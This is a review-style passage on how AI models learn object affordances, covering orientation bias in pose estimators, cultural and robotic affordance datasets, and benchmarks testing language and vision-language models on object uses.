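Photographs of cars with the label "ride" formed two clusters. One was closer to cups, knives and other hand-held objects, and its photographs showed hands on the steering wheel more clearly. The other had more pictures of whole cars, with the people less visible. No label mentioned hands or steering wheels, so the model got this distinction from the photographs, which contain information that the caption "person driving a car" leaves out.

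But photographs of hands on a wheel are usually close-ups, so the model might have been separating near views from distant ones. Henlein and colleagues inspected the clusters by eye and did not test for this. One test would be to cover the hands in the close-ups and see whether those images move to the other cluster.

### Objects that are nearly always upright

Henlein and colleagues also studied orientation, which is a large part of an object's habitat. Annotators recorded which way the front and top of the object pointed in 1,200 HICO-DET images, with 120 images for each of ten types: apples, bicycles, bottles, cars, chairs, cups, dogs, horses, knives and umbrellas. The researchers used these records to test PoseContrast, a model that estimates an object's orientation from a picture. They compared it with two simple strategies, always guessing that the object was upright and facing the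 camera, and always guessing the commonest orientation for that type of object. These are the shares of correct answers for six of the ten types:

| Object | Always upright and facing the camera | Always the commonest orientation | PoseContrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Chair | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Cup | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Horse | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Knife | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
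| Umbrella | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

PoseContrast did worse on knives than a baseline that always guesses the most common orientation. Henlein and colleagues report that PoseContrast predicted the default view, upright and facing the camera, for almost all objects. They trace this to its training data, ObjectNet3D, a collection of more than 90,000 images in which bottles, for example, are almost always upright. Rotating the training images helped little, because rotating a side view of an object doesn't show its front.

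This account understates PoseContrast's accuracy, which was higher than always guessing the most common orientation would achieve for seven of the ten types. That guess was right for only 27 per cent of chairs, while the model was right for 58 per cent, so it must have given a different answer for at least 31 per cent of them. The bias is clearest for objects such as knives, which people turn in many directions during use.

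This matters for learning habitats because a model trained mostly on upright bottles has few examples for learning to recognise other positions. That gives it little basis for connecting words such as "upside down" to what it sees, or for learning that a bottle must be upright to be filled.

Henlein and colleagues used annotations of photographs, not the model's predictions, to work out how each object was oriented relative to the person using it. The tops of bottles and cups pointed towards the person much more often in telic uses, as they do when someone drinks. People held knives in many positions, but mostly with the blade down and away from themselves. The orientation of chairs and bicycles depended less on the kind of affordance.

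A picture of someone drinking shows the bottle's position during the action, which may differ from the position required beforehand. Such pictures also show only successful uses. For a model to learn that a cup must be upright before anyone can fill it, its training data must also include cups in other positions, with some indication that filling them would fail.

### Other settings, bodies and customs

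The orientation results cover only ten of HICO-DET's 80 object types. Henlein and colleagues trained AffordanceUPT on labels assigned to verb-object pairs rather than to individual images, so holding an umbrella gets the same label whether the person is sheltering under it or carrying it in case of rain. The annotators labeled affordances separately in the 1,200 images, but the model did not train on those labels. Henlein and colleagues also acknowledge that two categories may be too few. Repairing a car, for example, is not the car's purpose, but it keeps the car usable for that purpose.

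*MessyNav* (2026), a study of robots that move obstacles out of their way, uses labels that depend on the setting. An annotator who knew one robot's abilities decided which of 217 objects in 100 images the robot could interact with. A chair counts as interactive unless there is a glass vase on the seat, and a suitcase does unless it has caution tape on it. Unlike the labels in HOI datasets, these reflect what a non-human body can do. They also mix what the robot can do with what it is allowed to do, since it could still push a suitcase that has caution tape on it.

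Telic affordances also vary with custom. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) relabelled Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of household objects and activities from 63 countries, according to what the objects are for. One household in Malawi used charcoal to clean teeth, while another in Togo used it for cooking. A single list of purposes for charcoal could easily miss tooth cleaning.

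Nwatu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the descriptions of use, and 21 people in seven countries judged that 90 per cent of those they checked fitted the pictures. The researchers then used CLIP to find images from these descriptions instead of from object names. This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer households in recall (the share of the right images that CLIP found) by a median of six percentage points, but overall recall fell. Given a description of something that cleans dishes and utensils, CLIP returned pictures of dishes and cutlery. It seems to have matched the nouns rather than the object's use.

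Several other recent datasets pair images with language about how objects are used, mostly to train or test models that mark the part of an object where an action applies. *Panoramic Affordance Prediction* (2026) has 13,943 such questions and answers, each with a marked region of an image. *Affordance Agent Harness* (2026) describes the ReasonAff dataset, which includes requests such as finding a safe place to hold a cup.

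Programs now generate much of this data. *AffordAny* (2026) automatically generates 31,899 instructions for interacting with parts of objects. *Affogato* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses existing AI models to generate 750,000 maps of where actions apply, each with a written query, without human labelling. Like captions written by models, these instructions and queries may reflect what the models learned from text more than what the pictures show.

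## Tests of models on objects described in words

The more a model can learn about affordances from text, the less it needs to learn from images. Researchers have tested this since at least 2000 by describing objects to models in words and checking whether the models can tell what someone could do with the objects. Early models failed at tasks that later models do easily, but several of the successful models had also trained on images, so their success may not come from text alone.

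### Finding verbs with word vectors

A program that plays a text adventure game has to type commands such as "open door", and most verbs do nothing to most objects. Fulda, Ricks and colleagues (2017), in *What can you do with a rock?*, tried to find sensible verbs using word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They listed 15 verbs and nouns that go together, such as "sing song", "drink water" and "ride horse", and averaged the difference between the two vectors in each pair:

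a = (1/m) Σ (vᵢ − nᵢ)

Here *v* is the verb's vector, *n* is the noun's and *m* is the number of pairs. The program adds *a* to the vector for a new noun and returns the verbs nearest to the result. For "sword", these included "unsheathe", "wield" and "impale". A game-playing program that chose from 30 such verbs instead of 1,000 did better most of the time.

For "apple", however, the nearest verbs included "install" and "reboot", because Wikipedia contains more text about the company than the fruit. Each word had a single vector regardless of the sentence around it, so the method could not account for a cup being upside down. Fulda and colleagues were also looking for reasonable actions rather than ones that are merely possible, such as, in their example, eating a pencil.

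Loureiro and Jorge (2018), in *Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling*, built on the Indexical Hypothesis, which holds that readers combine the affordances of different things. Their program went through a billion words of Wikipedia and recorded who does what to what. From "John drinks red wine slowly", it would record John as a drinker and wine as something to drink. Given two nouns, it looked for verbs describing actions that the first can do and the second can undergo. For "man" and "cup", it found "drink", "pour" and "spill".

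Loureiro and Jorge reported that "newspaper" and "face" gave "cover", "expose" and "poke". This seems to counter Glenberg and Robertson's argument that word statistics could not show that a newspaper would shield someone's face from the wind, but it may be an accident of wording, since newspapers also cover elections and expose scandals. Loureiro and Jorge did not report a result for "matchbook", and they evaluated their vectors only against people's judgements of word similarity.

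### Links that people rarely write down

*Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) tested whether language models can make inferences such as that a robot runs on electricity if someone plugs it in. The researchers expected models to have trouble with these inferences because of reporting bias. Annotators looked at 1,024 objects in COCO photographs and recorded the actions that came to mind and which of 50 properties each object had. The researchers then trained several language models to judge, from words alone, whether an action suits an object and whether a property goes with an action. BERT, a model from 2018, performed best.

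They scored the models by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of the right pairs that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The baseline in this table ignores what the word is paired with and always gives the usual answer for that action or property.

| Task | Baseline | BERT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and action, all pairs together | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
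| Action and property, all pairs together | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Action and property, averaged over actions | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Action and property, averaged over properties | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Forbes and colleagues concluded that models learn only the associations that people explicitly write down. BERT matched verbs to objects about as well as an expert but was much worse at connecting actions with properties.

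Both parts of this conclusion are less certain than they look. The baseline scored 0.82 on objects and actions without using the object, so BERT's 0.88 is weak evidence that it had learned what particular objects afford. The gap on properties almost disappears when all the pairs are scored together instead of property by property. The expert also judged only 50 sampled pairs for each task, or about one for each property, which is very few for a score averaged over properties.

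Forbes and colleagues also found that BERT did no better on words that are common in text. They took this as a sign that more data would not help and models would need new designs. Later models of broadly the same design, trained on far more text, have improved greatly on related tests.

### Surprisal, and a shirt for drying feet

Glenberg and Robertson's experiments showed that people distinguish workable from unworkable uses of objects, but LSA does not. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, repeated the first of these experiments with people and three newer models: BERT, RoBERTa (a similar model with more training) and GPT-3. They used the original 18 scenarios, including one in which Erik dries his feet with a towel, his shirt or his glasses.

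Their main measure was surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context)

For example, if a model gives "shirt" a probability of 1 in 64 and "glasses" 1 in 256, their surprisals are 6 and 8 bits. Each extra bit means the word is half as likely. Psychologists use surprisal because it tracks human reading. According to *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024), it correlates strongly with how long people take to read words and with the N400, an electrical response in the brain.

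GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so the probability it assigns to "glasses" after "He used his" does not take "to dry his feet" into account. Jones and colleagues therefore took two measurements from it, one for the object alone and one averaged over the object and the rest of the sentence. BERT and RoBERTa can use the words on both sides of the object. The table shows which measures differed significantly between versions of the scenarios.

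| Measure | Shirt or glasses | Towel or shirt |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, cosine between sentences | No | No |
| BERT, cosine between key words | No | Yes |
| BERT, surprisal | No | No |
| RoBERTa, surprisal | No | Yes |
| GPT-3, surprisal of the object | Yes (p = 0.003) | No |
| GPT-3, surprisal of the object and what follows | Yes (p = 0.010) | No |

GPT-3 was the only model that distinguished objects that would work from those that would not. It did not reliably distinguish the towel from the shirt, although towels are more closely associated with drying. A model that relied only on association should have shown the opposite pattern. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on text alone, so this result contradicts the strong claim that text cannot supply such distinctions.

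Jones and colleagues then asked whether GPT-3's surprisal could explain people's judgements. They recruited 142 students and kept the data from 123, who rated how sensible the sentences were on the original seven-point scale. Each student read only one version of each scenario and so could not compare the versions. The best GPT-3 measure, the surprisal of the object alone, explained 13 per cent of the variance in the ratings for workable and unworkable uses. A label marking each use as workable or unworkable explained 34 per cent. Adding the label to any of the models' measures also improved the predictions, so people were responding to something that the measures did not capture.

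The label was a demanding standard, though, because Glenberg and Robertson wrote the scenarios so that readers would accept one use and reject the other. The label is therefore close to a summary of the expected ratings. Surprisal also depends on much besides affordances. "He used his glasses to" is an ordinary way to begin a sentence about reading, so "glasses" may be fairly predictable there even if the model encodes the fact that glasses don't absorb water. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) similarly reports that language models' predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones.

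Jones and colleagues offered several explanations for the remaining gap. One, from Glenberg, is that people simulate the action using their experience of having a body. GPT-3 might also lack innate concepts, a way to reason deliberately, or somewhere to hold the intermediate steps of a thought. Or it might have needed more data.

In 2012 Brendan Johns and Michael Jones added people's descriptions of how things look and feel to a text model, and the model's similarity scores then ranked the three kinds of object in the same order as people did. This suggests that LSA lacked perceptual information, but it does not show that the information has to come from perception, since GPT-3 partly learned the distinction from text alone.

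### The thermos, the hairpin and the home-made mop

Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones described three of the scenarios for a general audience in The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying* (2023). GPT-3 favoured a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, and a hamburger bun over a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair. Despite these striking mistakes, GPT-3 did distinguish the two kinds of object overall in the set the scenarios came from.

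Glenberg and Jones could not measure GPT-4's surprisal because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities, so they asked it direct questions. GPT-4 answered all three correctly. They then made up a new question, asking whether a cup or a light bulb would hold water better with its bottom cut off. GPT-4 wrongly chose the cup. Cutting the bottom off a cup leaves a tube, while cutting one end off a bulb leaves something like a small bowl.

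Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, gave the models a more systematic test with stories that psychologists had written for a 2004 study. In one story, Jane ties a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill. Later, John finds the object and presses the cloth against another spill. Other versions change one fact:

- The bundle consists of plastic bags (physical structure).
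- John presses the bare wooden end against the water (action).
- The cloth got stuck to the stick by accident (history).
- John picks the object up absent-mindedly while looking for food (goal).

Each version comes with three questions: whether the water gets wiped up, whether the story illustrates what a mop does, and whether "mop" is an appropriate name for the object. Similar stories involve a pencil and a whistle.

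People's answers to the first two questions depended much more on structure and action than on history and goal. For the name, structure mattered most. GPT-4's answers followed the same pattern. Their Spearman correlation with people's answers (a measure of how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order) was 0.88 for yes-or-no answers and 0.92 on a seven-point scale. GPT-3's highest correlation was not far behind, at 0.81, but GPT-3 weighed history against structure and goal against action in the expected way in only four of six comparisons. Its answers about whether an object would work also followed much the same pattern as its answers about what to call the object, while people's answers to these two questions followed different patterns.

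Unlike a list of verbs, the stories test knowledge of structure and habitat, since the verbs listed for a mop stay the same when it is held the wrong way up. However, the stories cover only three objects, and one was flawed. A man whispers his dog's name into a shell instead of blowing the shell as a whistle, which was meant to fail but might well bring the dog.

### Objects in ordinary sentences

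*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models take context into account when judging what people can do with an object. For example, a person can roll an apple but not an apple logo. The researchers picked out the physical objects in sentences that others had collected for research on inference. Trained annotators then judged whether people could perform each of 15 actions on each object, including grasping, lifting, riding and pouring from it. This produced labels for 2,368 sentence-object pairs.

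A model gets credit for a correct action only if it scores that action above every incorrect one for the same object. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 got 41 per cent and the open model Falcon-40B got 43, while random answers got 18. The much smaller RoBERTa got 55 per cent when filling in a blank and 64 after training on a separate inference task. In a small study, untrained people were right in 88 per cent of cases.

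The scoring rule exaggerates the failure of the larger models. They answered yes or no, which Adak and colleagues counted as 1 or 0. A single wrong "yes" therefore ties with all the right ones, and the model gets no points for that object. RoBERTa gave each action a graded score, so ties were much less likely. The human figure is comparable only if the same rule was applied to people.

RoBERTa's score for filling in blanks rose from 55 to 77 per cent after training on 124 examples. That few examples could hardly teach a model what hundreds of other objects afford, so the training probably taught it how to use information it already had. It may also have taught the model which answers are common, since people can lift 851 of the objects in the dataset but write with only three. Some errors suggest that the models were matching words, such as when one model's top choice for "table salt" was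 to sit on it.

Adak and colleagues also added pictures, either photographs retrieved for their similarity to each sentence or scenes drawn by an image generator. CLIP's accuracy rose from 47 per cent with text alone to 56 with photographs and 61 with generated images. Combining CLIP's predictions with those of the two models trained on inference raised one model's accuracy from 64 to 79 per cent and lowered the other's from 65 to 62. An image generated from a sentence cannot add information about the particular object described and at most shows what such objects usually look like.

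### Replacing a missing tool

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik asked people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. For drawing a circle without a compass, for instance, the choices were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. The correct choice was the teapot, although the ruler is more closely associated with compasses. Adults chose correctly 95.7 per cent of the time, children 85.2, GPT-4 75.9 and GPT-3.5 58.9.

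Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new, harder problems of this kind. Each had one object that would work, two that were associated with the missing tool but unsuitable, and one irrelevant object. For carrying water without a glass, the choices included a plate, a fork and a swimming cap. In a first experiment, GPT-4o answered 85 per cent of the problems correctly when told to assess every object before choosing, less than one percentage point below the average of 100 people. When it could name only its choice, it scored about 12 points below them.

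The second experiment involved 296 people, divided among three conditions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Four objects in words | Nine objects in words | Four objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object | 86.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each object | 81.0 | – | 59.7 |
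| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | – |

Avoiding associated objects would not be enough to reach GPT-4o's scores. It would leave two of four choices, or five of nine, and guessing among those would give 50 or 20 per cent. Having the models assess each object helped less than in the first experiment, probably because all the models could now explain their answers, but it still brought GPT-4o statistically level with people. This fits the idea that GPT-3 had lacked a way to reason deliberately, and is hard to explain if what GPT-3 lacked was a body.

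Replacing an object's name with a picture made no significant difference to people or GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 28 points. This condition tests whether a model can use the same knowledge when it sees an object as when it reads the object's name. It shows little about what pictures add, because none of the problems depended on a detail that only the picture showed, such as whether a cup was already full.

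The models' explanations reveal more than their scores. GPT-3.5 wrote that a swimming cap is no use for carrying water because its purpose is to keep water out. GPT-4o suggested turning the cap over to make a container, which amounts to finding the right habitat for the affordance. Both models did badly when asked to choose a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They rejected the ruler as too blunt and usually chose a peeler, while 80 per cent of people chose the ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without handling such objects, it may be hard to learn how easily a thin, hard edge goes through a cucumber. Text rarely mentions cutting vegetables with a ruler, and a photograph of someone doing it would not show how much force it takes.

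### Hiding the object's name

A model given the word "knife" can answer "cutting" from memory. *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by hiding the object and making the test a game of twenty questions. The model is given eight possible affordances, only one of which belongs to the hidden object. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before guessing which one. Another model answers them from a checked list of the object's properties. The test has 1,009 games, covering 454 objects and 59 affordances.

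| Player | Games won (%) | Average questions in games won |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| A fixed list of 20 questions | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.8 | 16.9 |

The human figure comes from five people who played 30 per cent of the games. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a 2026 model, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how the strongest models at the end of 2026 perform.

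When Jiang and colleagues gave models the object's name and a multiple-choice question, the models scored between 54.6 and 75.6 per cent on a sample of the games, much higher than when the name was hidden. With the name hidden, models could name the object afterwards in fewer than one in ten of the games they won. They did better on affordances that follow from one property. Across the models, the success rate was 55.2 per cent for conducting heat, which a model can infer from the object being metal, but 3.8 per cent for sinking in water, which depends on the material, any hollow space inside, and whether the object soaks up water.

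The game also measures skill at asking questions. Jiang and colleagues quantified this by estimating how likely each affordance was before and after an answer, based on which of a set of sample objects still fitted. The information gained at turn t is

IGₜ = Σ bₜ(a) log₂ [bₜ(a) / bₜ₋₁(a)]

where b(a) is the estimated probability of affordance a. If all eight affordances are equally likely and an answer rules out four of them, the gain is 1 bit. The models' early questions were useful, but after the fifth the gain fell towards zero as they kept asking. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacked knowledge of affordances or that it was bad at finding out about the object. Even with the name given, the best model got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so hiding the name cannot be the whole difficulty.

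Written rules about which properties each affordance requires helped the small models by 4 to 15 points but made GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse. The rules covered only about two-thirds of the games. Every model improved when the rules included the right affordance, by 17.7 points on average, but success fell by 25 points when they covered only wrong ones.

In *CreativityBench* (2026), ten models had to solve problems by repurposing available objects. They often picked a plausible object but failed to identify the right part of it or the physical mechanism that would make it work. Performance soon stopped improving with model size, and step-by-step reasoning helped little. This contrasts with GPT-4o's results on missing tools, perhaps because reasoning helps a model compare a few given objects more than it helps it construct a solution. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal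 Models* (2026) similarly found that prompting a model to list parts and their affordances organised its answer but did not ensure that the chosen part had the properties the task needed.

### What explains the later successes?

One explanation is that text already contained the knowledge, but only larger models could extract it. GPT-3's surprisal results support this, since it trained only on text. So does GPT-3.5's score of 47 per cent on missing tools, where guessing would give 25 per cent and half the choices were misleading. But the scores near human level come from GPT-4o, which also trained on images. GPT-4o differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not published, so nobody can tell from these tests how much of the improvement came from images. Measuring that would require comparing models that differ only in whether they trained on images.

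There is a serious possibility that GPT-4's training data included the answers to the oldest items. The scenarios with the thermos and the map had been in print for more than 20 years when GPT-4 got them right, and the mop stories for almost as long. GPT-4 failed the new question about the light bulb, as one would expect if it had memorised the old answers, but a single question is weak evidence.

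Leakage explains the newer results less well. Gjerde and colleagues wrote their own problems. The web has plenty of advice on taking hot dishes out of the oven with a towel, but probably very little on sweeping the floor with a wig, and GPT-4o chose the wig every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes stated the relevant fact, such as that swimming caps are waterproof, but failed to apply it and rejected the object. Jiang and colleagues also altered the properties of objects in 30 games, for example by making a blade soft and flexible, so that a different affordance became correct. The four models they tested won 30 to 50 per cent of the altered games and 20 to 43 per cent of the originals. In the altered games, the models seldom chose the normal object's affordance.

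It is less clear that the models use this knowledge to understand language. Before giving GPT-3 the stories about mops, pencils and whistles, Musker and Pavlick asked it 15 direct questions about the objects. It answered 13 correctly. For example, it said that a mop made of unabsorbent material would not work. Yet its judgements of the stories did not follow the human pattern. Answering questions about affordances correctly therefore does not guarantee that a model will apply that knowledge when it reads about someone using an object. Musker and Pavlick are also cautious about GPT-4's success. They argue that if a model without experience of the physical world can pass a test designed for people, passing may not require that experience.

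In most of these tests, researchers ask the model directly how an object can be used. People who heard "Pour the egg in the bowl over the flour" in the experiments used their knowledge of which egg could be poured to interpret the sentence, although nobody had asked them about it. Giving a language model the kettle request with a written description of the table would be an equivalent test. Measuring surprisal comes closer to this than direct questions do, because it measures how a model processes a sentence when nobody has asked it about affordances. Glenberg and Jones could not measure surprisal in GPT-4, but researchers can measure it in any model whose weights they can download.

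## Benchmarks that ask vision-language models what objects afford

A benchmark for VLMs can show a picture of a cup, rather than the word "cup", and ask what someone could do with it. In the tests here, researchers decide the right answers in advance, unlike in studies that collect free descriptions of a scene. This makes marking easy, but the scores depend heavily on the marking rule and on whose list of uses counts as right. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so their scores don't show what the best models could do at the end of 2026.

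### Choosing every correct use

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, introduced A4Bench, which has 2,000 questions about pictures. One question asks which of these statements describe what the pictured object affords:

- It can show direction.
- It can measure precise time.
- It is essential for navigating in the wilderness.
- It can draw accurate circles.
- It is a small device that works by the Earth's magnetic field.

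If the picture shows a magnetic compass, the statements about direction, navigation and magnetism are correct, while the one about circles is wrong because it describes a drawing compass. The magnetism statement describes how a compass works rather than what it can be used for, so the benchmark tests more than affordances. The questions refer only to "this object" and don't include the number of correct statements. The main scoring rule is exact match, which requires a model to choose every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

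Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest exact-match score of the 17 models, at 18.05 per cent, while people scored between 81 and 85 per cent. Wang and colleagues also used more lenient scoring methods. In this table of percentages, the second column gives the share of all statements, right and wrong, that the model or person correctly chose or left out.

| | Exact match | Statements handled correctly | Precision | Recall |
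|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, highest score | 85.3 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| People, lowest score | 81.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 18.1 | 60.3 | 68.3 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.6 | 59.9 | 61.4 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 15.1 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 33.4 |
| Random guessing | 5.6 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 57.8 |

The models chose too few statements. Gemini 2.0 Pro found only 39 per cent of the correct ones, fewer than random guessing would, because guessing selects about half of all statements. The models may have partly misunderstood the task, since the human participants saw example questions first and the models did not. But only 68 per cent of the statements Gemini chose were correct, so choosing too few cannot explain all its errors.

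Experts and models also made the questions harder by taking turns revising each one until the model answered wrongly. They did not revise the questions until people failed, so the gap between people and models is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions about the same objects.

About a third of the questions concern affordances that depend on context. These are the best model score and the range of human scores for each kind, in per cent:

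| What the affordance depends on | Example | Random guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing through a misleading appearance | A pillow that looks like a fire hydrant | 44.9 | 69.5 | 84–87 |
| Time | Concrete that people can walk on once it has cured | 1.4 | 13.3 | 81–84 |
| Culture | A thumbs-up that hails a taxi in some places | 0.9 | 24.6 | 79–85 |
| The individual | A stroller that seats an infant but not an adult | 0.1 | 12.3 | 76–82 |

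It is unclear whether context was the main difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 14.9 per cent on fixed affordances and 14.3 per cent on context-dependent ones, while Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 14.8 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues left questions about misleading appearances out of the context average because they are easy to guess, but counted them in the overall score, which is why Gemini's overall score of 18.05 is higher than both of its averages.

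### Listing an object's uses

*PAC Bench*, by Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, tested whether VLMs know the properties, affordances and constraints that matter to a robot handling objects. For the affordance test, annotators listed up to three common actions for each of 115 kinds of object. For a chair, they listed sitting on it, climbing on it and putting objects on it. Models had to name what an object affords, and the researchers recorded whether each answer included at least one listed action and whether it included all of them.

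Averaged over types of object and camera views, Llama 4 Scout named at least one listed action 40.9 per cent of the time, the best result. GPT-4.1 did so 18.5 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.9 per cent. Almost every score for naming all the listed actions was zero, though GPT-4.1 scored 20 per cent for home fixtures.

The averages are sensitive to small categories, which count as much as large ones. Every model scored either 0 or 100 per cent on musical instruments, which suggests the category contains a single object. Llama 4 Scout scored 100 per cent there, which added about six points to its average of 40.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on all three sets of photographs taken around a humanoid robot, although the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 54 and 66 per cent on them. The zeros seem more likely to come from a formatting or marking error than from a complete inability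 to answer.

The lists are another weakness. Gundawar and colleagues acknowledge that a single annotator wrote the list for each kind of object, and they did not test how often other people would write the same one. In the robot's photographs, the most common entry was "act as weight". This is true of most solid objects, but few people would mention it if asked what a cup is good for.

The test is also a poor measure of what models learn from pictures. The question names the type of object, so a model could answer from its training text without using the photograph. For the web photographs, the answers are assigned by object type rather than by picture, so an overturned chair would have the same list of answers as an upright one.

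### How the marking rule changes the result

Suppose that four models give these invented answers about the chair. The correct list is sitting, climbing, and putting things on it.

| Answer | At least one | All | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit | Yes | No | No | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Sit, put things on it, stack it | Yes | No | No | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sit, climb, put things on it, prop a door open | Yes | Yes | No | 0.75 | 1.00 |
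| Sit, climb, put things on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same four answers score 100 per cent if one listed use is enough, 50 per cent if all listed uses are required, and 25 per cent under exact match. The model that suggested propping a door open with a chair fails under exact match, although people do use chairs that way. Exact match makes more sense in A4Bench, where models choose from fixed statements, than for open-ended answers, because no list can include every use.

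Strict rules also magnify differences. If a model handles each of n statements correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is

P(exact match) = pⁿ

With five statements per question, a model that is right about each one 60 per cent of the time would get only 8 per cent of questions completely right, while a person who is right 93 per cent of the time would get 70 per cent. A gap of 33 points would therefore become one of 62. The real scores are higher, partly because errors on the same question tend to go together. Even under the lenient rule, A4Bench's models were far behind people and not far above random guessing.

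A similar calculation applies to PAC Bench. If a model names each of three listed uses with probability q, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)³ and P(all) = q³

Llama 4 Scout named at least one use for 41 per cent of objects. If each object has three listed uses and the model names each independently with probability q, then q is about 0.16, and the model would name all three for only 0.4 per cent of objects. With two listed uses, it would name both for about 5 per cent. The near-zero scores for full lists are therefore roughly what one would expect from the lenient scores, and add little evidence that models know an object's main use but lack a fuller understanding of it.

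### Objects in the wrong position

PAC Bench's constraint questions come closer to testing habitats. In one photograph, a pen holder is inverted on a table in front of a humanoid robot. The question is whether a ball can go inside the holder, and the correct answer is no, because the holder is inverted. Of the 53 questions about such photographs, 20 involve an inverted object and six more involve one that isn't upright. Others involve a marker with its cap on or a cube that would not balance on a pyramid.

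GPT-4.1 Mini did best, with 24.5 per cent when shown the scene from the side. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 18.8 per cent from that view and GPT-4.1 got 13.2, while several models got none right. These results are poor, and a listener needs this kind of fact when someone with a full kettle asks for a container.

However, the right answer to all 53 questions begins with "no". The low scores suggest that a model also had to give the expected reason, but the test has no matching photographs of upright pen holders, so a right answer does not show that a model can tell whether a holder is upright. Some questions may also have lowered scores by asking whether the robot can "keep" the ball in the holder, where many English speakers would say "put".

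Gundawar and colleagues also made simulated scenes with coloured blocks, in which the camera angle strongly affected the results. When asked about taking a block from underneath another, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected warning in 90 per cent of scenes viewed from the front, 60 per cent from the side and 30 per cent from the robot's position. Each view had only ten scenes, so one answer changes the score by ten points. Still, the risk of the upper block falling did not depend on the camera angle, so a model that reliably recognised it should not have varied so much.

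### Affordances for other bodies

A model trained mostly on pictures of people might treat every affordance as a human one. Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*. They described a cylindrical robot, 30 cm wide and 50 cm tall, and gave each of six versions one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. The scooping robot, for example, could pick up objects from the ground that weighed less than a kilogram and were no more than 30 cm wide.

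The models received pictures of 100 objects, some from real robots and others from Google's video generator Veo 3, and listed what the robot could do with each object. A program compared their words with human labels and counted a pair as a match if its embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.45. For comparison, the models also listed what a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person could do with the objects.

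For the humanoid, Claude had an average F1 score of 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. Gemini had the best average for the other robots, at 0.50. These scores don't show that Gemini understood the other robots better than the humanoid, because the humanoid's labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting. A model that suggested throwing a tennis ball got no credit, even though that is a good answer. Models made fewer such suggestions when the robot was described as having one ability.

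The models did adapt their answers to the body, at least to some extent. They were much better at recognising what the pushing robot could push than at listing pushing among the humanoid's actions. But the description of the pushing robot mentions pushing, so a model could repeat the word without working out what the body allows. Applying a limit that follows from the body is harder, and here the models made more revealing mistakes:

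- The lifting robot could lift only what it could get underneath. GPT-5 and Claude said that it could lift objects on the ground, although a robot 50 cm tall cannot get under them.
- The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood. The models suggested a golf ball, a screwdriver and a pot of paint.

Only one object, which appeared 11 times, was in a position where the robot could lift it, so the lifting result depends on very few positive examples. The cutting mistakes are also debatable, since many screwdrivers have plastic handles. Apart from these two abilities, the models mostly erred by missing possible actions. Jones and colleagues point out that this is safer for a robot than attempting impossible actions, but the robot may overlook useful ones.

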